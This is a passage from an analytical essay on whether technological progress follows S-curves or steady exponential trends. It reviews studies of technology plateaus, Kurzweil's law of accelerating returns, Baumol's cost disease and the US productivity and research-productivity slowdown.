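Step And Wait did best, but its lead is less impressive than it looks. Predicting no change beat the logistic and exponential curves when those used no other factors. Five years is shorter than the typical wait between improvements for several of these technologies, so predicting no change will often be right. Step And Wait was the best or joint best model for 10 of the 25 technologies, and for five of those its error rounded to zero, presumably because nothing improved during the test. The logistic curve was best or joint best for five. Two other models with irregular jumps did no better overall than the S-curves. When the researchers expressed errors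 as percentages and included the other factors, Step And Wait only tied with the logistic, Gompertz and exponential curves. The test is good evidence that smooth curves poorly predict the next five years of a single method, but much weaker evidence about the shape of progress over half a century.

#### What lengthens a wait

Waits between improvements were longer, and the improvements smaller, when more technologies competed in the same market. This fits the idea that rivals divide a limited supply of money and researchers, and counts against the idea that competition speeds up breakthroughs. But the causation could also run the other way, since new technologies may enter a market because the established ones have stalled. The data don't include research spending, so they can't show whether engineers kept working on a technology during a wait or had moved on.

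Waits between improvements were shorter for newer technologies and for those that had already improved many times. Sood and colleagues suggest that newer technologies benefit from larger research budgets and better tools. Part of the difference might come from gaps in the records, because a wait looks longer when a small improvement goes unrecorded, which probably happened more often in 1900 than in 2000.

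Once the model had accounted for these factors and for each technology's usual pace, earlier waits were of almost no further help in predicting the length of the next one. Technologies with long past waits tended to take larger steps, although an unadjusted comparison across the 25 technologies suggests the opposite.

#### Steps in electronic components

A much larger data set also shows uneven progress. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used about 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components. They focused on 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each one, they found the level that only the top 1% of a year's products reached, and treated the highest such level to date as the frontier. They counted a rise of more than about 26% from one observation to the next as a substantial advance.

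These advances formed 63 episodes, 49 of which (78%) lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year accounted for 79% of the total gain on average, compared with a third under steady growth. There were exceptions. Memory clock speeds rose more gradually, and the output current of one kind of voltage regulator hardly changed.

Some of this unevenness follows from the definitions. In a wider sample of 204 capabilities, substantial advances occurred in about 11% of the yearly observations. Even if they were scattered at random, about 89% of episodes would last a single year. The three-year windows also begin with a large gain by design. The results therefore rule out smooth growth in most of these capabilities, but they are compatible with large gains arriving at random.

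M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to predict the advances. They started with four measures of the frontier's history, then added 20 more on the products for sale and the firms that made them. The extra information made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years.

### Steady exponential trends

The case for steady progress comes mainly from longer and broader records. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and plastics to Japanese beer. Their basic model is a random walk with drift:

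y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is its average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock. Each year's change starts from the previous year's cost, so an unlucky year does not make a lucky one more likely. If μ is negative, the cost falls exponentially in the long run, but random shocks make the path uneven.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by placing themselves at dates in the past and forecasting what came next. They estimated each trend from only the five most recent yearly changes and made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The model also predicts how large the errors should be. Measured in units of a typical yearly shock, the average squared error is:

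(m − 1) / (m − 3) × (τ + τ² / m)

Here, m is the number of past changes and τ is the number of years ahead being forecast. The first term in the second bracket comes from shocks that accumulate, and the other from misjudging the trend. With m = 5, the result is 2.4 for one year ahead and 60 for ten. The typical error is the square root of this, so it grows from about 1.5 times a typical yearly shock to 7.7 times. The actual errors grew at about the expected rate once Farmer and Lafond accounted for similarities between shocks in neighbouring years. They conclude that trends sometimes break, but not often enough to make forecasting useless.

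Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, is an alternative to an exponential trend over time. Nagy and colleagues compared several such rules in 2013 on nearly the same data and found that these two performed about equally well and better than the rest, according to Farmer and Lafond. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. The two rules are equivalent while cumulative production grows exponentially.

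Christopher Magee of MIT and his colleagues found similar regularity in performance. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (Benson and Magee, 2018) reports improvement rates from 3.1% to 65% a year, with each technology's rate roughly constant over time. On this view, S-curves are short pieces of a longer, noisy exponential trend. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) points out that some of the best-known cases of flattening were temporary or, as in Christensen's disk-drive study, occurred at individual firms.

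Singh and colleagues also estimated improvement rates for 1,757 groups of technologies, covering 97% of US patents, based on how central each group's patents are in the citation network. The estimates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair and wrinkle removal to 228.8% for some network software. The method assumes that each group improves at a constant rate, so the estimates can't be evidence that it does.

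### How both can be right

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. If engineers improve a lamp by 10% a year in the laboratory, but their company launches a new model only every three years, the best lamp on sale stays the same between launches and improves by 33% at each one. Counting only the best product on sale therefore shows plateaus and jumps even when the research advances steadily. Singh and colleagues also use record-setting products, but they draw a trend line through the records and ignore the flat periods between them. Launch schedules can explain waits of two or three years, but they hardly explain why gas-discharge lamps did not improve for almost 20.

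Cost can also fall while the best available performance stays the same, as when flying got cheaper without getting faster. Farmer and Lafond's figures are mostly costs, and many are yearly averages, which smooth out sudden changes. Sood and colleagues left out cost.

The studies also differ in scope. The cost of aluminium or ammonia reflects whatever processes producers use, so it can keep falling after one process stalls. Magee's groups are narrower, because each has one function and one body of knowledge, but they still include many firms, components and product generations. Any of these can level off while the group improves. Sood and Tellis followed one scientific principle at a time, so the plateaus they found are mostly in individual methods.

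Even a constant trend will produce flat stretches by chance, so slow technologies will often appear stuck when their trend hasn't changed. Farmer and Lafond estimate that the cost of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, changed by −0.45 log units a year on average, a fall of about 36%, with a typical shock of 0.38. If shocks are independent and follow a bell curve, the cost fails to fall in about 12% of single years but over only 0.4% of five-year periods. Aluminium's trend is −0.02, with a typical shock of 0.08, so its cost fails to fall in about 40% of single years and over roughly 29% of five-year periods.

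A more serious problem for the exponential view is that unsuccessful technologies are largely missing from the data. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. They disclosed this choice, and it makes sense for studying how improving technologies improve, but it means their results can't show how often technologies stop improving for good. The original 66 were not a random sample either. They were chosen mainly because data existed, and people rarely collect decades of figures on unsuccessful technologies. Sood and Tellis reduced this problem by including every technology that had ever reached the seven markets they studied, even if it stayed in a niche, but their data still leave out technologies that failed in the laboratory.

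Together, the studies suggest that exponential trends best describe successful technologies over decades, while steps best describe a single method over a few years. Neither pattern rules out ceilings like the one that stopped silicon clock speeds from rising.

### What a flat stretch says about the future

The early part of a logistic curve is nearly exponential, so data from before the midpoint are little help in estimating the ceiling. This makes it easy to fit both a logistic and an exponential curve to the same data, as *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) does for AI. Tsai and colleagues note that no forecasting method is generally accepted as the best.

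A flat stretch is some evidence that a method has reached its ceiling, and the evidence is stronger if the method used to improve often. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a method has reached its ceiling, and that otherwise it has a 10% chance of improving each year. A method below its ceiling will go ten years without improving about 35% of the time. After ten flat years, the probability of a ceiling rises from 20% to about 42%, and after 20 flat years to about 67%. If the method had improved only once every 20 years on average, ten flat years would raise the probability to just 29%. The starting figure of 20% is invented, and in practice it should come from theory or from what other firms have achieved with the same method.

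M'Hamdi and Jeong found no reliable sign that an advance in electronic components becomes more likely the longer it has been since the last one. The chance of an advance seemed to fall slightly as time passed, but the effect disappeared when they allowed for periods in which advances were generally more or less common.

If progress comes in steps, shortening a plateau means shortening the wait for the next step. The long-run rate of improvement is roughly the average step divided by the average wait. For gas-discharge lamps, a gain of 31% every 14 years is about 2% a year. Cutting the wait to seven years would double that to about 4% if the steps stayed the same size. If the steps also shrank by half, as when a company launches products twice as often with half the improvement in each, the long-run rate would stay the same.

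## How technology as a whole can advance while single fields stall

Technology as a whole can keep advancing while many fields stall, because new methods replace old ones, different fields stall at different times, and gains in one field give other fields better tools. But one stalled field can slow everything else if people can't do without what it produces.

### Succession

The first mechanism is succession, in which a new method takes over as the old one levels off. In the earlier example, the S-curve had a ceiling of 100 units, a midpoint in year 20 and k = 0.2. Engineers might also be working on a second method with the same k, a ceiling of 1,000 units and a midpoint in year 40.

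The second method delivers less than the first until year 28. In year 20, for example, it delivers 18 units and the first delivers 50. In year 28 both deliver about 83 units, but the first is growing by about 3% a year and the second by about 18%, so the field speeds up just as its original method nears its ceiling. If a third method follows 20 years after the second, with ten times the second's ceiling, it overtakes the second in year 48, at about 830 units.

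A tenfold gain every 20 years is about 12% a year, since 10^(1/20) is 1.122. If new methods arrive only every 40 years, growth falls to about 6%, and the field has an obvious plateau. Performance creeps from 88 units in year 30 to just under 100 in year 49, when the second method finally takes over. The general formula is:

Yearly growth = R^(1/T) − 1

R is the new ceiling divided by the old one, and T is the number of years between new methods.

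| New ceiling ÷ old ceiling | New method every 20 years | New method every 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 12.2% | 5.9% |
| 100 | 25.9% | 12.2% |

In many fields, a new method improves on the old one by less than tenfold. Robinson (1980), in *Technological Learning, Technological Substitution, and Technological Change*, compares the efficiency at which old and new methods eventually level off. The ratio runs to powers of ten for computers over hand calculation, but is probably not far from one for mechanised fruit picking over hand picking. A field can therefore regularly get new methods and still hardly advance.

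Successor technologies can also become more expensive to develop and then stop appearing. Oil refiners make petrol partly by "cracking" heavier oils into lighter ones. The first cracking process, introduced in 1913, doubled the petrol from each barrel and cost $92,000 to develop. Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, reports that the processes of 1922, 1936 and 1942 improved performance by a further 22%, 35% and 25%, and cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million. Together, these three roughly doubled performance in 29 years, or about 2.5% a year. Ayres found no further improvement after 1942. He uses the case to show that each gain costs more than the last, but the 1936 process gave about as much improvement per dollar as the 1922 one, while the 1942 process gave clearly less.

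#### Why some successors never take over

A new method usually starts out worse than the old one, so someone has to pay for it while it catches up. In Robinson's model of competing products, a new product that costs ten times as much as the established one makes heavy losses, attracts little investment and never develops. It needs customers who will pay more for a special use. Plastics, for example, first replaced expensive materials such as tortoiseshell and whalebone, and only later competed with glass, metal and wood.

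The new method may also depend on other technologies that aren't ready. Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor, who study business strategy, examined this in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (2016). They followed ten generations of lithography equipment, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon, between 1972 and 2009. Some generations took over the market almost immediately, some took ten years to do so, and some never did.

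A lithography machine needs a suitable light source, a lens, a mask that carries the pattern and a light-sensitive coating on the silicon. Adner and Kapoor found that a new generation of machines took over quickly when all of these were ready for it and improving them could do little more for the old generation. It took longest when some were not yet ready and better lenses or coatings could keep the old machines competitive. Ten cases from one industry are a small sample, but they are a reason not to assume that a better machine will soon replace a worse one.

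But a field can keep advancing even when the successor to its current technology arrives late. Chipmakers began mass production with extreme ultraviolet light only around 2019, after more than 30 years of research. Meanwhile, they kept printing smaller features with the previous kind of light, partly by putting water between the lens and the silicon.

### Kurzweil's claim

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) proposes as a general law that every method follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, but a new method then takes over. He argues that together these S-curves form "a continuing exponential".

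Kurzweil's main evidence is the computing speed per inflation-adjusted $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001, so he believed that growth was itself getting faster.

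He explained this with a simple model. Computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and new knowledge arrives in proportion to computing power. If W is knowledge and c is a constant, then:

dW/dt = c × W

This equation gives exponential growth. With c = 0.1 per year, W grows about 148-fold in 50 years. Kurzweil adds that spending on computing also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate rise over time.

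The result depends heavily on the assumption that ideas don't get harder to find. If new knowledge instead arrives in proportion to the square root of W, then starting from W = 1 with the same c, knowledge grows only about 12-fold in 50 years, and its growth rate falls from 10% a year to below 3%. Sustaining 10% growth would require research effort to grow by 5% a year. That is much closer to what Bloom and colleagues found for chips.

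Kurzweil's forecast also proved too optimistic. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, his estimate of a human brain's capacity, by around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card went on sale in late 2022 for $1,599, or about $900 in 2000 dollars. It can do roughly 7 × 10^14 of the low-precision calculations that neural networks use each second, about a thirtieth of what Kurzweil predicted. Computing kept getting cheaper rapidly through more than one change of design, but the rate of improvement did not accelerate as he had predicted.

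#### The case against a general law

Nothing guarantees that the next method exists, or that anyone will find it in time. Kurzweil replies mainly by pointing to history, since computing had already advanced through at least four changes of method. But records like this are easy to find in hindsight. Suppose 100 fields each have a 70% chance of finding a successor whenever a method levels off. About 24 of them will do so four times in a row. Someone who studies only those 24 will see an unbroken exponential, although each still has a 30% chance of stalling the next time a method levels off.

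Critics have accused Kurzweil of this kind of selection. In *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity Is Near*, posted on the forum LessWrong, the reviewer suspected that Kurzweil had cherry-picked the examples in his 2005 book. A reader replied, fairly, that the complaint needed specifics. The stalls in airliner speed after 1958 and in oil cracking after 1942 are two examples.

By contrast, Heylighen uses transport speed as evidence of acceleration. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007), he argues that progress is uneven but tends to accelerate, because greater efficiency leaves more time and energy for research. He cites, among other examples, the time needed to travel around the world, which fell from more than two years for Magellan's ships to two weeks by plane in 1945 and less than a day for "present-day supersonic planes", although airlines had retired Concorde in 2003.

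In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Tuomi objects to how broadly people apply Moore's law, the best-known example. It began as an observation about the cheapest way to manufacture chips, and writers later extended it to processor performance, the economics of computing and social development.

The forecaster Theodore Modis raised a different objection, that even if computing or technology as a whole has grown exponentially so far, this could be the steep middle of one very large S-curve. According to Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Kurzweil replied that he and Modis disagreed only about when the curve would level off. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil also accepted that physics sets a final limit, but he placed it beyond this century.

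Past data can't settle this argument, because S-curves look exponential at first. Fitting an S-curve doesn't make a forecast reliable either. Fisher and Severini point out that Modis fitted one to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at around 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet. Modis misjudged this ceiling even though it couldn't exceed 100%, so any estimate of a ceiling for all of technology is little more than a guess.

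Succession therefore explains well how some fields have grown for a century, but it gives little reason to expect any particular field to keep growing. Technology as a whole is more likely to keep advancing than any one chain of methods, because it can advance even if some chains end.

### Averaging over many fields

In *Isolated narratives of progress*, the essayist Rohit Krishnan describes overall progress as the sum of many S-curves that rise at different speeds. A field's curve in turn combines the curves of its methods, and a method's curve combines those of its components. Magnetic recording density, for instance, rose steadily while one type of component after another seemed to level off.

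Adding up growth across many fields hides most of the plateaus in single fields. In a simple model, 100 fields of equal size each stall in half of all years and grow by 4% in the rest, independently of one another. Each field's growth averages 2%, but in any given year it is 2 percentage points above or below that. Total growth also averages 2%, but it typically deviates by only 2 / √100, or 0.2 points, so it stays between about 1.6% and 2.4% in nearly every year.

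In a typical year, between 40 and 60 of these fields are stalled, while dozens of others are still improving. Even an accurate list of stalled or improving fields therefore doesn't help in judging whether progress as a whole has slowed.

This smoothing is weaker when a few fields dominate. If one of the 100 fields accounts for half the economy, the typical deviation rises from 0.2 points to about 1 point, because total growth is 2 points lower when that field stalls than when it grows.

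Averaging across fields makes total growth steadier but can't create it. If every field eventually stalled for good and no new ones appeared, the average growth rate would steadily fall to zero. The total keeps growing only if stalled fields recover or new fields replace them. A stalled field can recover either through succession or with help from another field.

### Spillover

Spillover happens when one field's gains become another field's tools or materials. Ayres gives several cases:

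- Navigators in the seventeenth century knew that they needed a clock that would keep time on a moving ship. Such a clock needed good spring steel, which was hard to make until Benjamin Huntsman developed a new steel process in the 1740s.
- James Watt's steam engine needed accurately bored cylinders. John Wilkinson's boring machine of 1774 made it possible to produce them commercially.
- Electricity made aluminium cheap enough to use in large amounts, and aluminium made a viable aircraft industry possible.

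Research effort inside a field can be a poor guide to when its plateau will end, because progress may depend on technology from outside the field. Watchmakers, for example, could not have solved the first problem by working harder on clocks. Ayres argues that the chance of a major innovation depends very strongly on the state of the supporting technology.

The effect can also be sudden, even when the supporting technology improves gradually. Smelting iron ore takes a furnace temperature of about 1,100°C, but making steel in bulk takes more than 1,540°C. A 50°C gain therefore mattered far more at 1,500°C than at 1,300°C. Henry Bessemer passed the threshold in the 1850s by blowing air through molten iron, which burned off the carbon and heated the metal. Cheap steel then made possible skyscrapers, large suspension bridges, barbed wire and much else, in fields that had gained almost nothing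 from years of small increases in furnace temperature.

Computer chess shows how spillover from another field can restart progress in one that looks stuck. Ayres wrote in 1987 that the best chess programs were still well below the best human players, that progress had slowed, and that nobody was still predicting how long the gap would last. Ten years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. It used custom chips that let it examine around 200 million positions a second, so much of the advance came from chipmaking.

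Spillover makes a field's own progress harder to measure. Suppose electronics make up 10% of a machine's cost and become 30% cheaper every year. The machine's total cost falls by 3% in the first year even if its designers change nothing. Each later year adds a smaller saving, because the total can never exceed 10%, and after ten years almost all of the electronics cost has gone. Measuring the designers' own progress therefore requires holding the prices of the machine's inputs constant.

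### When plateaus coincide

Spillover makes fields depend on each other, so it also weakens the averaging that keeps overall progress steady. If many fields use the same input and it stops improving, they can all stall together.

Ayres describes how slow progress in metallurgy held back engineering throughout the nineteenth century. Manufacturers needed accurate machine tools to produce guns, clocks, sewing machines or farm machinery in quantity, and those tools depended on the quality of the metal and on existing machine tools. Counting guns, clocks and sewing machines as three separate plateaus would have meant counting one metalworking problem three times. Similarly, after 2004, many kinds of software stopped getting large automatic gains from faster processors at about the same time.

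In the example of 100 equal fields, suppose shared inputs give each pair of fields a correlation of 0.25. The typical deviation in total growth then rises from 0.2 points to about 1 point, so growth between 1% and 3% becomes normal. Adding more fields hardly reduces the deviation, which is still about 1 point with 1,000 fields.

Krishnan thinks this kind of dependence explains long slowdowns in technology as a whole. In his account, major breakthroughs need advances from several fields at once, and at least one important input, such as steel or ammonia, has to become much cheaper. Overall progress seems to pause while these separate advances catch up with one another.

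Arithmetic supports part of this. If an advance has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the average wait is 10 years. A breakthrough that needs three such advances has to wait for the slowest, which takes about 18 years on average, and one that needs six takes about 24. Breakthroughs that depend on more advances therefore take longer, even when each field is as productive as before.

But Krishnan's theory is hard to test. He doesn't estimate how long a pause should last, so almost any slowdown could count as a period of waiting. He admits that the boundaries between fields and between breakthroughs are partly arbitrary, and says this is the most likely reason his argument would fail. A better test would check whether the stalled fields share an input and whether fields that don't use it kept advancing. If both are true, the shared input is a plausible cause. If even fields with little in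 common slowed at the same time, it makes more sense to look for a broader cause, such as a fall in research spending.

### How one stalled field can hold back the rest

Each field's weight in the total, treated as fixed so far, changes as some things become cheaper and people spend their money differently. The American economist William Baumol showed in 1967 that this can slow growth in the whole economy, an argument now known as Baumol's cost disease.

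Suppose an economy produces only medicine and nursing care. Workers who make medicine become 4% more productive every year, while nurses' productivity never changes. At the start, people spend half their money on each, so total output grows by about 2% a year. Suppose also that people need the two in fixed proportions, such as one unit of medicine for every unit of nursing care. As productivity rises, fewer workers are needed to make medicine, and the rest move into nursing to keep the two in proportion.

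If workers in the first field can each make A units and those in the second can each make B, one unit of both takes 1/A + 1/B workers. Output per worker is therefore:

Output = 1 / (1/A + 1/B)

With A and B both equal to 1 at the start, and A growing by 4% a year, the economy develops as follows.

| Year | Share of spending on the stalled field | Growth of the total | Output compared with year 0 |
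|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.0% | 1.00 |
| 25 | 73% | 1.1% | 1.45 |
| 50 | 88% | 0.5% | 1.75 |
| 100 | 98% | 0.1% | 1.96 |

After a century, workers in the first field are 50 times as productive as they were at the start, but total output hasn't quite doubled and never will. If spending had stayed evenly split, output would have grown about sevenfold.

Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption. If people readily replaced the expensive product with the cheap one, spending would shift towards the cheap one instead, and total growth would rise towards 4%. The damage from a stall depends on how easily people can do without the stalled field. A stall in airliner speed is mostly an inconvenience, since passengers can put up with a long flight. A stall in housing or medical care does more damage because there is no good substitute.

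Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones extended Baumol's argument to automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). Even if machines become extremely good at most tasks, essential tasks that are hard to improve can still limit growth. In their model, growth can stay steady if automation keeps spreading to new tasks, because this moves work out of the stalled part of the economy.

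Fields can also hold each other back through the inputs they supply, regardless of what people buy. Fisher and Severini describe research by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Christina Patterson in which a field with little innovation slows the fields that need complementary innovations from it, and the slowed fields may then become bottlenecks for others. Robinson argued similarly in 1980 that improving the parts of a technological system doesn't guarantee a better whole.

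Baumol's effect also changes where a breakthrough is most valuable. In year 0 of the two-field example, a tenfold improvement in either field would raise total output by about 82%. By year 50, a tenfold improvement in the field that kept advancing would raise it by only 12%, while the same improvement in the stalled field would raise it by about 370%.

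## Whether technology as a whole has slowed

The claim that technology has slowed can mean that overall progress is slower than it used to be, or that keeping up the pace of progress takes more and more research effort. Chips fit only the second description, since their density grew steadily for decades while research productivity fell. For the American economy as a whole, both claims are probably true, but the evidence for the second is stronger.

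### The productivity record

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon estimated growth in US total factor productivity back to 1890. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes official figures for private business outside farming from 1987 onwards.

| Period | Total factor productivity growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–70 | 1.9% | Gordon |
| 1970–94 | 0.6% | Gordon |
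| 1994–2004 | 1.0% | Gordon |
| 2004–14 | 0.4% | Gordon |
| 1990–2000 | 0.9% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2000–07 | 1.3% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2007–19 | 0.6% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2019–25 | 1.0% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

Productivity rises about 2.6-fold in 50 years if it grows 1.9% a year, but by about 35% if it grows 0.6% a year. The two series cover different parts of the economy, but both show faster growth around 2000, as computers and the internet spread, and then a very slow decade. Growth in output per person also slowed. It was about 2.5% a year from 1948 to 1973, 2% from 1974 to 1999 and 1.4% since 2000 (Ritter 2026, *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*).

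Productivity growth has picked up a little since 2019, but the recovery looks much stronger in output per hour than in total factor productivity. The San Francisco Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, reports in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) that output per hour of work grew by 2.5% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5% from 2005 to 2022. But output per hour also rises when companies give each worker more equipment, and they have been spending heavily on AI. Total factor productivity, which excludes the effect of extra equipment, grew by only 1.1% in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

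Even that may overstate technological progress, because a factory that runs its machines for an extra shift can produce more without better technology. After adjusting for how hard companies used their workers and machines, the San Francisco Fed estimates that total factor productivity fell by 0.4% over the same year. Technology is unlikely to have got worse, though, and quarterly estimates like these are noisy.

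The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that sorts history into periods of high and low growth. With data through the end of 2025, the model gave a 57% probability of a high-growth period based on output per hour, but only 21% based on total factor productivity. When rerun as if it were 1997, during what turned out to be a boom, the model gave similarly mixed results. A new boom could therefore have begun without yet showing clearly in the figures.

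Looking industry by industry doesn't help much in judging whether technology as a whole has slowed. Total factor productivity fell in 70 of 86 American manufacturing industries in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but across private business as a whole it grew that year, and faster than the 1.5% it grew in 2024.

### Cowen and Gordon on the slowdown

*The Great Stagnation* (2011), by Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, helped make the slowdown a public argument. Cowen argued that America had grown rich on "low-hanging fruit" and had used up most of it. The country had settled its free land, sent most of its bright but unschooled children to school, and put the big inventions of the late nineteenth century to use. He pointed out that the median American family's income roughly doubled between 1947 and 1973, then rose by only 22% over the next 31 years. He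 thought the internet was a real breakthrough but that it produced more enjoyment than income or jobs. He expected the stagnation to end eventually.

Median income is a poor measure of technological progress, though, because it can stall when the gains go to the rich or when employers pay more for health insurance and less in wages. Total factor productivity avoids these problems. It also slowed in the early 1970s, so it supports Cowen's case better than median income, his main statistic.

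Gordon argued that the century from 1870 to 1970 was unique because so much of its progress could happen only once. Running water reached nearly every American home, so most people no longer had to carry water. Travel went from the speed of a horse to the speed of a jet, and airline timetables show that it has not become faster since. In his account, fast progress since 1970 has been concentrated in entertainment, communication and computing, which make up a limited part of what people spend money on.

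This explains well why one wave of growth ended, but inventions still to come could each bring a one-time gain of their own. Gordon's colleague at Northwestern, the economic historian Joel Mokyr, expects more such waves because science keeps getting better instruments. Gordon forecast that output per hour would grow by 1.2% a year between 2015 and 2040. In private business outside farming, it grew by 2.2% a year from 2019 to 2025. His forecast covers the whole economy, where growth is usually somewhat lower, and it has 14 years left to run, but so far it looks too pessimistic.

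### Could the slowdown be a measurement error?

The main reply to both authors is that statisticians miss much of today's progress. A search engine or a free map adds little to measured output, however useful people find it, and improvements to a phone count only to the extent that statisticians adjust its price for quality.

Philippe Aghion and colleagues estimated in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (2019) that official figures understated American growth by about half a percentage point a year between 1983 and 2013, mainly because statisticians handle new products badly when the old ones disappear. But an error of constant size can't create a slowdown. If official growth fell from 1.9% to 0.6% while true growth fell from 2.4% to 1.1%, both fell by 1.3 points. The error would have had to grow to explain the slow years after 2005, and Aghion and colleagues found that it grew too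 little.

Gordon argues that the error used to be larger. American price statistics left out cars until well after the Model T had become cheap, and no index measured the value of no longer worrying about typhoid in the water.

Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, tested the mismeasurement explanation in another way in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). If productivity had kept growing after 2004 at its earlier pace, Americans would have produced at least $2.7 trillion more in 2015. Estimates of the unmeasured value of the internet fall far short of that. The slowdown also occurred in dozens of countries, and it was no worse in those that used or produced more digital technology. Mismeasurement probably distorts the slowdown somewhat, but it doesn't account for all of it.

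The slowdown could come from slower invention, but it could also come from older workforces or from Baumol's effect, in which spending shifts towards services whose productivity barely grows. To find out whether research itself has changed, economists have to compare what it produces with what goes into it.

### How Bloom and colleagues measured research

Research productivity is growth divided by research effort, so Bloom and colleagues' findings depend on how they measure those two quantities. They measure effort as research spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker. If an industry spends $1 billion a year on research and such workers earn $100,000, it has 10,000 "effective researchers", even if half the money went to laboratories. Dividing by the wage keeps rising salaries from looking like rising effort and lets them count machines and people in the same unit.

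"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures a field's output by whatever the field is trying to improve, expressed as a growth rate where possible. For chips, it uses the growth rate of density. It measures effort by adding up the relevant research spending of chipmakers and the companies that make their manufacturing equipment. That effort has risen 18-fold since the early 1970s. Density kept growing at the same pace, so research productivity fell 18-fold.

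The crop study covers corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat. Their American yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, without growing any faster over time, while research effort on better corn seed rose more than 20-fold between 1969 and 2009. The table gives a range for each crop because the economists also used a broader measure of effort, which adds research on protecting crops from weeds and pests.

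| Case | Period | Yearly change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% to −6.2% |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −7.3% to −4.4% |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1% to −3.3% |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −3.5% |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | −5.1% |

Cotton on the broader measure is the only exception. The decline for drugs is only half as steep as in Eroom's law, which holds that the number of new drugs per research dollar halves every nine years. One reason is that Eroom's law uses spending adjusted for consumer prices, while Bloom and colleagues adjust it for wages, which have risen faster. The two estimates also cover different periods.

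The number of new drugs is a poor measure of health, so the economists also looked at how much longer people lived because fewer died of a given disease. They compared this with the number of scientific papers or clinical trials on the disease. In the mid-1980s, there were more than eight extra years of life per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial. By 2006 the figure was just over one. But cancer research productivity rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so the result for the whole period depends heavily on whether one counts papers or trials. Death rates also depend on smoking and screening, and a trial can extend lives long after it is published, so this measure would be weak evidence on its own.

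For the whole economy, research productivity is growth in total factor productivity divided by research effort, measured as national investment in what statisticians call intellectual property products. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, effort rose 23-fold while growth fell by nearly half, so research productivity fell 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. Most of the fall comes from the rise in effort. Even if the slowdown in growth were entirely a measurement error and growth had stayed constant, research productivity would still have fallen 23-fold.

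At this rate of decline, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant. Researchers are about 2% of the American labour force. If the whole increase came from adding researchers and the labour force stayed the same size, their share would reach 64% after 65 years.

### Whether new fields make up for old ones

Research productivity can fall in corn and chips without much effect on technology as a whole. Every old field could have diminishing returns while new fields, with many easy discoveries left, kept average research productivity up. The same happens within a field when new methods replace old ones.

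Research productivity for the economy fell by 5.1% a year, which is within the range for single fields. It would have stayed roughly constant if new fields had fully offset the losses in older ones. New fields may well have slowed the decline, but they fell far short of stopping it.

The figure for the whole economy, however, could exaggerate how much harder research has become. Suppose 100 researchers can improve one product by 2% a year. If the economy goes from one such product to ten, it needs 1,000 researchers to improve them all at that rate, and it still grows by 2%. Research productivity for the economy has fallen tenfold, although no product has become harder to improve. Several growth theorists proposed in the 1990s that research was being spread across more products in this way. The studies of single fields are evidence against this explanation, because they count the researchers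 working on each product and still find that research productivity fell.

The main strength of the work by Bloom and colleagues is that each kind of evidence covers a gap in the other, but a gap remains for young fields. Chips, crops and drugs have decades of good data because they are old, and one would expect diminishing returns in old fields. The economists therefore also studied companies listed on the stock market, which can move into new products whenever they like. Research productivity fell in most of them, by around 10% a year on average. The exact rate is unreliable because it is based on sales and staff numbers, which depend on much besides research.

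### Challenges to the result

#### What counts as effort, and as growth

The national figure for effort measures spending on intellectual property products, which include software and what the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists as artistic originals, such as films, books and music, as well as research. A rise in spending on television dramas would therefore look like a fall in research productivity. But in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) instead counted researchers, using surveys that ask graduates what they do at work. They found that the share of the labour force in research had tripled since the 1960s, and the growth in their count of researchers is consistent with the spending figures.

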